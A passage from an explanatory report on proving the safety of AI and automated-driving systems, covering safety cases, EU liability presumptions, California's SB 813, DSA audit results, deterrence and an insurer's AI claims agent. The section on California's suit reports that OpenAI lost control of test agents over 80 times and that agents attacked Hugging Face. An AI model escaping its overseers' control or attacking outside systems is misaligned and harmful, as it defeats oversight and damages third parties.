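- **Claim:** the car will not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked van in a 30 km/h zone.
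- **Argument:** the car slows down near parked vans, and at the lower speed it can stop within the distance at which its sensors detect a person.
- **Evidence:** braking tests on a track, thousands of simulated pedestrians, and sensor recordings from real streets.

An assessor can challenge any of the three. For example, the braking tests may be sound, but the simulated pedestrians may walk more predictably than children do, so the authorities also judge whether the simulations are credible. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which describes the January draft, the authorities may ask for demonstrations, audits or more tests.

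Every claim applies within an operational design domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work, such as particular roads, speeds and weather. A manufacturer can therefore prove a claim about dry city streets first and address snow later.

The manufacturer must also run a safety management system and submit it to audits. The system consists of the company's procedures for finding and reducing risks from design to retirement. The audits cover the organisation that will keep changing the software after approval. Sandhu and colleagues add that the rules assume a car does not learn new driving behaviour by itself on the road, so the approved version can't diverge from the tested one.

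After the sale, the manufacturer must report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where the rules require it, and submit safety data every year. Collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the approved conditions are all reportable. Each car carries a data recorder. The January draft required the recorder to resist manipulation and produce data in standard formats, and it required the manufacturer to supply whatever an outsider needs to interpret the data. Such a rule would have helped the plaintiffs in the Autopilot case.

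#### The careful driver

The system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver", but the rules set no crash rate for such a driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises draft guidance under which manufacturers explain how they determine and apply the concept, and no approach counts as better than another.

The choice of comparison can decide the result. Suppose drivers in a city average 3 injury crashes per million miles, and sober, attentive drivers average 2. A system with 2.5 is safer than the average driver but more dangerous than the careful one. The wording favours the stricter comparison, but data on careful drivers are harder to collect, and a manufacturer has an incentive to prefer a high estimate of their crash rate. An authority should set the reference figure before it sees the system's results, as the insurer's auditor does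 with the number of pairs.

Japan's representative told the forum in March that the rules rely less on strict pass-or-fail tests than on the safety case, the management system and reporting from the road (GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced* (2026)). This lets authorities use their judgement and manufacturers argue their case. China's representative had already described a national regulation that adds more detailed provisions to the draft (GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026)).

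Officials are still correcting the text. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the papers for an October meeting in Sydney. A British paper found that some requirements had no matching assessment and some assessments had no matching requirement. Japan raised the problem that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of a crash when a single AI model controls the car from camera input to steering. The European Commission proposed explicitly linking problems on the road to a review of the approval. Without that link, a manufacturer could prove compliance once and keep its approval even as reports of problems accumulated.

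#### Self-certification

In the United States and Canada, manufacturers certify their own vehicles. American safety standards must be specific and objective, so the regulator can still check a certified car against a numerical limit. But Sidley notes that no federal standard yet covers automated driving systems. It also thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the UN text. The American regulator is instead updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 31, 2027.

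The same car could therefore have the same safety case in the EU and the United States. In the EU, the manufacturer would have to persuade an authority before selling it. In the United States, no federal authority would have to accept the safety case first, and other road users would bear the risk that it was wrong until someone found a defect. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN standard to inform technical approval in Britain, which also plans separate authorisation and operator licensing under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024.

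### Safety cases and one-sided argument

A manufacturer that writes its own safety case has a reason to make it persuasive. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, argues that even honest engineers will look for evidence that a system is safe if their task is to show that it is. In traditional hazard analysis, they instead look for ways the system could kill someone.

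The Nimrod disaster is the standard example of an inadequate safety case. In 2006 a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had completed a safety case for it the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009) found that the people involved had assumed that an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway, and had treated the work as a paperwork exercise. They left about 40% of the hazards open. Haddon-Cave concluded that careful work would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

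The remedy is to appoint challengers, people whose job is to try to refute the safety case. They need the same access as the people who wrote it, and the regulator should pay them and decide whether to hire them again. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is an 80% chance that an agent is safe, that 95% of safe agents come with a convincing safety case, and that 80% of unsafe ones do too. Reading a convincing case then raises the probability that the agent is safe only to 83%. Now suppose a challenger rejects 70% of the convincing cases for unsafe agents and wrongly rejects 10% of those for safe ones. If a case survives the challenge, the probability rises to 93%, above the 91% threshold.

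These rates are invented, and a weak challenger would change little, but the comparison still shows why a regulator should ask how many bad systems would have produced an equally good document. Haddon-Cave wanted the documents renamed "risk cases", which would be a simple reminder to ask that question, though renaming them would not help anyone find a fault such as a fuel leak.

### Presumptions in European law

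A presumption can shift the burden of proof on one point without shifting it for the rest of the case. The AI Act contains one that favours developers. If a high-risk system follows a harmonised standard, the authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. A harmonised standard is one that a European standards body has written at the Commission's request and the Commission has listed in the EU's official journal.

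The presumption of compliance saves a small provider from having to devise its own proof. How well it protects the public depends on the standard. If a standard sets a maximum error rate and a way to measure it, following the standard is good evidence that a system complies. If it only requires a company to have a procedure for examining bias, following it shows only that the company has one. An authority can still act against a system that complies on paper but endangers people.

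#### The Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive helps victims. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A victim doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. The directive eases this in several ways:

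- **Disclosure:** once the victim has made the claim plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to hand over relevant evidence at its disposal. If it fails to, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- **Broken safety rules:** the court also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in normal use.
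- **Typical damage:** if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from the defect, the court presumes the causal link.
- **Excessive difficulty:** if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the victim need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely.

The manufacturer may rebut each of these presumptions. In the Autopilot case, the Florida judge refused to treat the car as defective, partly because she was not persuaded that Tesla had deliberately hidden the crash data. Under the directive, a manufacturer that failed to produce such data when ordered to would face a presumption of defect whatever its intentions.

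The words "at its disposal" leave a gap, because a manufacturer that never stored the data, or deleted them before anyone sued, has nothing to disclose. Tesla had the data but believed it didn't, and a court can't easily punish a failure to disclose that nobody has noticed.

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by December 9. If a country misses the deadline, victims there can't invoke the directive directly against a company, because a directive binds only states. They have to ask their courts to interpret existing national law, as far as its wording allows, in line with the directive.

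Even if a country implements the directive on time, the insurer's claimant will be no better off. She lost an insurance payment, and the directive covers only death, injury, damaged property and lost personal data.

#### The directive that the Commission withdrew

The AI Liability Directive, a companion proposal that the Commission made in 2022, would have fit her case more closely. It covered claims based on fault, including fault by a company that merely uses an AI system. In some circumstances, a court would have presumed that the company's fault had caused the system's output. Courts could also have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and presumed a breach of duty if the company refused.

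In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The claimant loses little, since the insurer's agent is probably not high-risk and the presumption would have helped her only if a court found causation excessively difficult to prove. But the withdrawal left the EU with no common rule on the burden of proof for harm that an AI system causes through an ordinary refusal. National equality laws fill part of the gap. Many require a company to disprove discrimination once the claimant has established facts that suggest it, and a few changed outcomes in paired tests would be such facts.

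### From legal shield to ordinary evidence in California

SB 813, California's law on independent verification organizations, went through three versions, each giving an outside check different weight in court. The first version offered developers far more protection than the final one.

| Version | Effect in a lawsuit | What an injured person could still do |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Certification is a complete defence | Prove intentional misconduct |
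| May 2025 | The court presumes that the certified system's developer took reasonable care | Produce evidence that it did not |
| As enacted, September 2026 | An audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case | Argue the whole case, including the quality of the audit |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee used an example to criticize the bill's first version. A company buys a certified driving system for its fleet, notices serious safety problems, and puts the cars on the road anyway, where one of them kills a pedestrian. The family could recover nothing from the company or the developer, because neither had meant to kill anyone. The committee also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards, and Fathom, the bill's sponsor, hoped to become a certifier.

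The presumption that replaced the defence would have been much milder. Someone who sues for negligence already has to prove a lack of care, so the presumption would probably have mattered most where the accident itself suggested carelessness and the victim had little other evidence. But in those cases the developer holds nearly all the evidence. According to Plural Policy's *SB 813* (2025), this version stalled in committee on May 23, 2025.

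The law that Governor Newsom signed (text in CalMatters' *SB 813*, 2026) does not change who bears the burden of proof. A court may consider the fact that an audit took place and decide how much weight to give it. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a firm liable. Mondaq calls the exact meaning of the clause unclear and reads it as a possible mitigating factor. An audit may also help an injured person if the report lists a weakness that the developer left unfixed for a year.

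The final version is the best of the three. It still lets a developer use a rigorous audit to persuade a jury, but gives little protection to one whose audit was lenient. The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out in 2025 that courts could already take good safety standards into account, so the clause may have changed less than either side hoped.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The case shows what proving a breach after the fact involves. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports the state's allegation that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and still chose to test them without proper oversight, in an environment with exploitable flaws. California argues that OpenAI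 created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law, partly by making misleading statements about safety.

No AI statute requires OpenAI to prove that its test environment was secure, so the state has to prove that it wasn't. Much of what the state knows comes from the company. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. In the complaint, quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the state says that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency. The state cannot meet its burden of proof with that claim.

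OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found, and points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. No court has ruled on any of the allegations. The state wants an order changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the conduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, so the order would matter much more than the penalties.

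The suit may also discourage other companies from counting their own incidents. OpenAI's count is now part of the case against it, and a company that had kept no count would have been harder to sue.

### Objections to putting the burden on developers

#### Nobody can prove a negative

An insurer can't prove that its agent will never discriminate, and a law that required such proof would amount to a ban. But Rule B allows 1 violation in 1,000 refusals, and 3,000 pairs without a violation can support the claim that an agent meets that standard, within the limits that apply to any test. The UN rules also forbid only unreasonable risk. The objection that compliance can't be proved is strongest against open-ended claims, such as that a model will never help anyone with a cyberattack. For such claims, a regulator should ask instead for a narrower claim about named abilities and safeguards, and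 acknowledge that it covers less.

#### Large companies can afford the proof

A safety case that costs €500,000 takes 0.05% of yearly revenue for a company with €1 billion in revenue and 10% for one with €5 million. In a related complaint about SB 813, BSA, a software industry group, said that a state-designated verifier might come to seem necessary even where other checks would be enough, and that legislators should first establish where verification is needed. The complaint is fair, and the threshold formula supports it by requiring little proof for systems that can do little harm.

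Suppliers could also bear part of the cost. One of the British papers for the Sydney meeting considers separate approval for a driving system that a supplier sells to several car makers, so that nobody has to assess it again for every car. It also warns that suppliers may withhold information and that legal responsibility may be unclear. An insurer that rents its model from a supplier would face both problems.

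Leaving everything to lawsuits favours small companies less than it seems to. A large company can pay for years of litigation, but a small one may go bankrupt after the first serious judgment, and then its victims get nothing.

#### Delay costs lives too

This is the best objection. Waymo's figures imply about 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. If a regulator had demanded 275 million miles without a death before letting the cars carry passengers, the cars would not have driven any of those 271.3 million miles, and people would have been hurt in the crashes that the cars avoided. Those injuries belong in *B*, and regulators easily forget them because nobody can identify the people whom the cars would have protected.

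Regulators can ask for less proof at first and limit what can go wrong. For example, a regulator can approve a car for a few mapped districts based on simulations and track tests, monitor every incident, and widen the area as the car drives more miles. An insurance regulator could similarly let an AI agent pay claims alone while a person reviews its refusals. This approach suits systems whose mistakes are small and visible, but it works poorly for a model that could do irreversible damage in its first week.

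### Who controls the evidence

The threshold helps a regulator decide whether to let a system run, but it doesn't settle disputes about single events, such as the three large payments whose approvals were lost with an hour of the log. A sensible rule for these disputes depends on who was in a position to preserve the evidence. **If a record that the operator had to keep is missing, the operator loses on any question the record would have settled**, unless it can prove its case with other evidence, such as a backup. The auditor's finding on the three payments remains "undecidable", and the regulator can use the rule to decide how to act on it.

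The main argument for the rule is that it removes an incentive to lose records. If the penalty for a missing approval record is smaller than the penalty for an unapproved payment, an insurer that knows it made an unapproved payment has an incentive to lose the log. The penalty for a missing record must therefore be at least as large as the penalty for the violation it could hide. Treating the payment as unapproved makes the two penalties equal.

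However, the rule will often find violations that did not happen. Of the 4,997 payments with surviving records, 9 lacked an approval. If the lost hour was typical, there is a 99.5% chance that all three payments were properly approved, and the insurer would answer for three violations that almost certainly never happened. That estimate holds only if nobody chose which hour to lose. The insurer can avoid this problem by keeping a second copy of the log, which costs far less than the dispute.

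The rule gives these results in other cases:

| Dispute | Who could have secured the evidence | Who loses |
|---|---|---|
| Three payments without an approval log | The insurer, which had to keep the log | The insurer |
| The insurer refuses to supply a copy of the agent for testing | The insurer | The insurer |
| A branch manager denies a shortfall in the Post Office's accounts | The Post Office, which relied on the system | The Post Office |
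| A claimant says she posted a form, and neither side has any trace of it | The claimant, who could have kept a receipt | The claimant |
| A refused wheelchair claim that has no fair pair | Nobody | The rule gives no answer |

The Post Office case is the best argument for the rule. If the Post Office had lost whenever it could not produce reliable records of a disputed transaction, it would have had to investigate its Horizon software before prosecuting anyone.

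Under Rule B, if the auditor finds between one and six changed outcomes in 3,000 pairs, the test is inconclusive even though no record is missing. The insurer controls the agent and can easily supply more runs, so it should lose if it refuses. If it cooperates and the larger test is also inconclusive, the supervisor must again weigh the harm of leaving the agent in service against the harm of stopping it.

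The rule also works only if someone specified the required records in advance. METR could not question or rerun the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because OpenAI had shut it down. If no law required OpenAI to keep that model available, California can't invoke the rule against OpenAI. Article 12 of the AI Act would help only slightly more, because a company is unlikely to lose a case for omitting a field that the article doesn't name. An auditable claim solves this problem for the insurer by listing the required records.

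Operators cannot obtain some records. If the insurer's model provider releases only summaries of the chain of thought, a duty to keep the full text would punish the insurer for another company's policy. The duty should then fall on the provider. Alternatively, a supervisor could forbid insurers to use a model for refusals unless the provider agrees to supply the text. Small insurers would have trouble negotiating such terms alone, which is a reason for the supervisor to set them for everyone.

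In the wheelchair claim, nobody failed to keep records, so the decision again depends on how much harm each possible error would do, this time in a single case. Suppose the repair costs €600, and going without a working wheelchair for months does the claimant three times as much harm. Paying a bad claim would then lose the insurer €600, and refusing a good one would do harm equivalent to €1,800, so the insurer should pay if the chance that the claim is good exceeds 600 / (600 + 1,800), or 25%.

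## Reaching a verdict and enforcing it

With a rule about missing records, the supervisor knows how to act on the three payments that have no surviving approval log. The auditor still has to write an opinion, and its wording determines how much a reader can rely on it. The insurer would rather publish "no concerns found" than "nine payments broke the rule", and an auditor who checked little enough could honestly write the first.

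### How findings become an opinion

Accountants give conclusions at two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor collects enough evidence to state whether the insurer complied. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for audits of the largest online platforms, defines this level as "high but not absolute". With limited assurance, the auditor does less work and concludes only that "nothing has come to our attention". Ciferi's *CSRD compliance 2026 guide* explains this wording for audits of companies' sustainability reports.

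Suppose an auditor checks 100 of the insurer's 5,000 large payments, chosen at random. Nine of the 5,000 have no approval, but the sample will miss all nine about 83% of the time. The auditor could then truthfully write that nothing had come to its attention.

The auditor also needs a materiality threshold, which is the size of error that would change the conclusion. Rule A allows no errors, so each of the nine is material. If it allowed errors in 0.5% of large payments, or 25 of them, the nine would merit only a comment. The auditor has to set the threshold, like the decision rule, before seeing the results.

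In financial auditing, an opinion takes one of four forms:

- **Unqualified:** the accounts are sound.
- **Qualified:** the accounts are sound except for a stated problem.
- **Adverse:** the accounts as a whole are misleading.
- **Disclaimer:** the auditor could not get enough evidence to form an opinion.

Auditors of online platforms use a different scale, concluding "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" for each legal duty. "Positive with comments" is milder than a qualified opinion, because the auditor still finds that the platform complied with the duty. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with a 98% chance of meeting each of 50 independent duties would therefore get a negative overall opinion 64% of the time, so a reader learns much more from the conclusions on individual duties.

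### Three rounds of platform audits

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly independent audit of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The platform chooses and pays the auditor. KPMG, which is one of the auditors, counts the results of the first two rounds in its *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026).

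| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Services audited | 19 | 23 |
| Negative overall opinion | 84% of services | 83% of services |
| Positive conclusions on single duties | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

The last three rows suggest that compliance improved, but they are percentages of only the duties on which auditors reached a conclusion. They leave out many of the duties that the European Commission was investigating. A platform can therefore improve these figures by replacing an auditor who gives negative conclusions with one who reaches no conclusion.

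#### X changes its auditor

Albert (2025) reports in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that FTI Consulting, the first auditor of the social network X, was the only auditor in 2024 to give negative conclusions on the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content. FTI found, for example, that X had not properly examined how its recommendation system affected those risks.

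A platform whose audit is not fully positive has one month after receiving the auditor's recommendations to draw up a formal response. It must either adopt the recommendations or justify its refusal and describe any alternative measures. X refused FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, citing the Commission's open investigation and the uncertain meaning of the law. X then hired BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties under investigation.

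According to KPMG, X's 2025 report contained no negative conclusion on any duty, but its overall opinion was negative because so many investigations were open. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram faced the same problem and gave no overall opinion. The Commission's rules allow a negative overall opinion only if at least one conclusion is negative, so X's opinion does not follow them.

A new auditor is not always more lenient. The online marketplace AliExpress also changed auditors in 2025. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, report that AliExpress rated the risk of fraud on its site as "very low", while its 2026 auditor, FTI, found that it had not shown that its safeguards against illegal and unsafe goods were effective enough.

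#### What the auditors left out

Some auditors decline to judge duties that the Commission is investigating, arguing that it may hold evidence they have not seen. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, counters that nothing in Article 37 allows this. The accounting firm EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook on these grounds, although it said Facebook had cooperated fully. Albert suspects that the firms fear liability if the Commission later contradicts them.

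Holznagel is right about the result, whatever the motive. An auditor can always report what its own evidence supports and add that others may know more. An auditor that gives an undecidable verdict should name the missing record, and saying that the Commission might have something is not enough. By December 2025 the Commission had not formally addressed the practice. Scott and Jahangir found the practice again in the reports of late 2026, in which Deloitte excluded seven risks from its audit of the clothing marketplace Shein.

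The auditors also let platforms define their own duties. EY agreed with Facebook's owner, Meta, not to give opinions on what the law means, and measured Facebook against Meta's definitions. One provision bans targeted advertising based on profiling when a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Checkbox* that the audit treated a user's stated age as their real age. A 13-year-old who entered an adult's birth year would count as an adult, and the auditors would find no violation.

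The Commission's rules are partly to blame for this, although Holznagel blames the auditors instead. The rules require auditors to base their criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. If a platform meets a benchmark that the auditor considers too weak, the auditor must conclude "positive with comments".

Solarova and colleagues also found that a platform could get a worse result because its auditor was candid. KPMG admitted that it could not get enough evidence about every change to TikTok's recommendation system, and gave TikTok a negative conclusion. EY wrote that it had "validated with reasonable accuracy" how YouTube tells minors from adults, and gave YouTube a positive conclusion without publishing an accuracy figure. The confidential versions of the reports may contain the missing figures. But if KPMG's only problem was a lack of evidence, it should have given a verdict of "undecidable".

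Platforms' explanations of their own systems proved unreliable here too. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. They propose testing platforms with simulated users instead. An auditor could create some accounts that behave like minors and others that behave like adults, then compare the advertisements each group receives, much as the insurer's auditor compares pairs of claims.

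#### What the Commission relied on

By July 2026, the Commission had imposed three fines under the DSA: €120 million on X, €200 million on the marketplace Temu and €550 million on AliExpress, according to Jahangir (2026), in *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine*. In the AliExpress case, the Commission's own tests found that large numbers of illegal products were still circulating and that AliExpress had recommended or advertised many of them before effectively removing them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU fines AliExpress €550m as moderation failures leave users at risk* (2026). In 2024, AliExpress's auditor had given no conclusion on the duties concerned because the Commission was investigating them.

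Even FTI, the strictest auditor, missed a violation. It reviewed X's internal processes and concluded that X gave researchers the access to public data that the law requires, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act’s First Risk Assessments*. The Commission had already reached the opposite preliminary finding, and *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) lists restrictions on researchers' access among the three violations for which X was fined. An auditor who had applied for access as a researcher would have been more likely to notice these restrictions.

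The audits still have some value because they have made platforms disclose internal benchmarks that outsiders can now dispute. Facebook, for example, interprets "timely" complaint handling as within 72 hours. The Commission opened a review of the whole DSA on December 4, 2026 and aims to finish it by November 2027. It could use the review to stop auditors from refusing to judge duties under investigation, though *EU seeks public input on key digital law amid mixed outcomes* (The Brussels Times, 2026) does not list the audits among the review's topics.

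### The verdict on the insurer's agent

The insurer's auditor can avoid the worst of these problems because both sides agreed on the claims, records and decision rules beforehand. Suppose that none of the 3,000 pairs for Rule B changed outcome, and that the test copy behaved like the live agent on the 1,000 unchanged files. The report on the third quarter could then contain these findings:

- **Scope:** all 5,000 payments above €2,000 from July 1 to September 30, and all refusals for which the auditor could build a fair pair. The findings concern the model, instructions and tools that the agent used in that quarter.
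- **Rule A, contradicted:** nine payments had no prior approval in a complete approval log. Three more are undecidable because the insurer lost an hour of the log. The other 4,988 complied.
- **Rule B, supported within a bound:** with 95% confidence, the agent violates the rule in fewer than about 0.1% of refusals. The bound leaves out refusals without a fair pair, such as those for wheelchair repairs, and the report gives their number.
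- **The agent's explanations, leads only:** the auditor used them to pick extra claims to test. Neither verdict depends on them.

On the DSA's scale, the overall opinion would be negative, because the insurer broke one of the two rules. A newspaper might conclude from the word "negative" that the agent discriminates, which the evidence does not support. The insurer might advertise that an auditor had cleared its agent of discrimination and leave out the wheelchair claims. The auditor should publish both findings together, with their limits.

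The finding on Rule A is also more reliable, because it comes from matching every large payment, while the finding on Rule B depends on a sample.

#### Remedies, deadlines and re-tests

Each problem needs a remedy, a date and a way to check that the remedy worked. The deadlines here are examples.

| Problem | Remedy | Deadline | Re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine payments without approval | Staff release every large payment until a program blocks those that lack a matching approval | Staff: at once; program: 30 days | Match every large payment in the next full quarter |
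| A lost hour of the approval log | Keep a second copy and send a daily hash to an outside witness | 7 days | Restore a random day from the copy |
| Refusals without a fair pair | A person decides these claims | 14 days | Check who decided each one |

The insurer should also establish whether it owed the money in the nine payments and the three undecidable ones. An approval might have stopped an overpayment or changed nothing.

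These remedies need an order from the supervisor. If they were only recommendations, the insurer could disagree with the auditor and hire another, as X did. The supervisor should also choose who does the re-test, or at least require the insurer to give the new auditor the old report.

### When the verdict expires

The finding that nine payments broke Rule A in the third quarter will never expire, because it is about the past. The finding on Rule B has a shorter life, since claimants and the supervisor will want to rely on it in later quarters, when the agent may have changed. Brundage and colleagues want every audit finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid. For the insurer, four kinds of event would end that validity:

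| Event | What nobody can assume any longer | New check |
|---|---|---|
| A new model version or new instructions | That the agent treats disability as it did in the test | New pairs |
| A new tool, such as access to a second bank account | That the bank's list covers every payment | A search for all routes the money can take |
| A new use, such as travel insurance | That the tested refusals resemble the real ones | Pairs from the new kind of claim |
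| An incident, such as a proven discriminatory refusal | That the test would have caught this failure | An investigation, then new pairs that include similar cases |

Yearly audits detect such changes late. The first DSA audits covered a period starting in August 2023, but the reports came out at the end of 2024, so some of the conduct they described was more than a year old. Solarova and colleagues add that by the time they wrote their paper, TikTok's explanations for its recommendations, which researchers had studied, had disappeared from the app.

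Brundage and colleagues propose combining three kinds of review. Periodic audits would examine things that change slowly, such as management and safety culture. A major change or a serious incident would trigger a separate review. Automated monitoring would track whatever can change from day to day.

Rule A is easy to monitor. A program can compare the bank's list with the approval log every night and report any unapproved payment by morning. At the third quarter's rate, the agent would make about 36 unapproved payments between yearly audits.

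Monitoring Rule B is harder because small changes take many tests to detect. Suppose the insurer runs 50 new pairs a week. If an update raises the violation rate to 5%, that week's pairs have a 92% chance of revealing it. If the rate rises only to 0.5%, five times the tolerance, the chance is 22%. The weekly runs would take 60 weeks to accumulate 3,000 pairs, so they can raise an alarm but cannot replace the full test after an update.

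A review triggered by an event works only if someone reports the event. The insurer rents its model, and the supplier might change it without telling anyone. The contract should require the supplier to announce every change, and the insurer can rerun a fixed set of old files each week to check whether the answers have changed.

### When a fine is too small to deter

A company that weighs the costs and benefits of breaking a rule will be deterred only if

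*F* × *d* > *G*

Here *F* is the fine, *d* is the probability that the authorities detect the violation and impose the fine, and *G* is what the company gains from the violation. The Illinois law on frontier developers caps the penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

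| Probability of detection and fine | Largest gain deterred, first violation | Largest gain deterred, later violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million |

With a 50% chance of detection, the law does not deter a first violation worth more than $500,000 to the developer. Each large developer subject to the yearly audit has revenue above $500 million a year, or about $9.6 million a week. Suppose one of them skips a safety test and releases its model a week earlier. If a tenth of one week's revenue is extra profit, it gains about $960,000, nearly twice the amount the fine can deter. Even certain detection would deter only gains of up to $1 million, so better audits cannot make up for a low maximum fine. The deterrent effect also depends on whether a court would count one episode as several violations.

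A maximum fine that rises with the company's turnover avoids this problem. The DSA allows fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover, as Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* notes. For a company with $500 million in turnover, the maximum is $30 million, which would deter gains of up to $15 million at the same 50% probability.

The formula also applies to Rule B. Suppose the insurer saves €600 each time its agent wrongly refuses a claim, and only one claimant in ten proves it. If the insurer pays only the €600 in each proven case, it keeps nine tenths of what it saved. Each proven case would have to cost the insurer more than €6,000 in total to remove the profit.

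The formula is less useful for mistakes, because a company can't weigh the gain from a violation it doesn't know about. Perhaps nobody at the insurer decided to let the nine payments through. A fine could still persuade managers to look for such errors, but the program that blocks unapproved payments would prevent them directly.

### New York's missing audits

New York City has the opposite problem to Illinois. Its fines can add up, but the city seldom detects violations. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that screen job candidates with automated tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary (Langley, 2026, *NYC Local Law 144*). They must also notify candidates at least ten business days in advance.

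For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for these documents at 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, under 5%, and notices from 13. Employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tool falls under the law, so an outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer broke the law or has no tool that it covers.

The city's enforcement agency had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Among 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations and the agency found one, according to RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The Comptroller's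 newsletter, reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency struggled most when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit.

If all 17 were real violations, the agency detected about 6% of them. Fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a full year could cost an employer about $546,000. At a 6% detection rate, the expected cost falls to roughly $32,000, assuming the agency examines the employer.

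The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders research into how such tools affect employees, but that research by itself will not uncover a missing audit. A simpler reform would require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses a covered tool. An employer that said nothing would then be breaking the law, and the agency could check the declarations against software vendors' customer lists.

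### Pressures other than fines

A bad audit can damage a company's reputation only if it stands out. When 83% of platforms receive a negative overall audit opinion, users have little reason to leave any one of them. A finding of "nine payments without approval" would probably worry the insurer's customers more, because it is specific and they can compare it with other insurers' results.

Large buyers can demand audits without waiting for a law. A city that hires an insurer for its employees could insist on a current verdict for both rules and the right to end the contract if either verdict lapses. This works only if the city has other insurers to choose from. A company that sells liability cover to AI developers could charge more to those without an audit. But it would care mainly about harms that lead to successful claims, and it doesn't have to pay a claimant who can't prove discrimination.

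Suspension is the strongest of these pressures because its cost grows with the value of the system. If the agent saves the insurer €200,000 a month, the insurer loses that much for each month of suspension, and the supervisor doesn't have to estimate what it gained from the violation. But stopping the agent entirely would leave 40,000 claims a quarter to staff who may not be able to handle them, and claimants would wait longer for their money. The supervisor can instead forbid the agent to release the 5,000 large payments until it passes the re-test, and let it keep settling the smaller claims.
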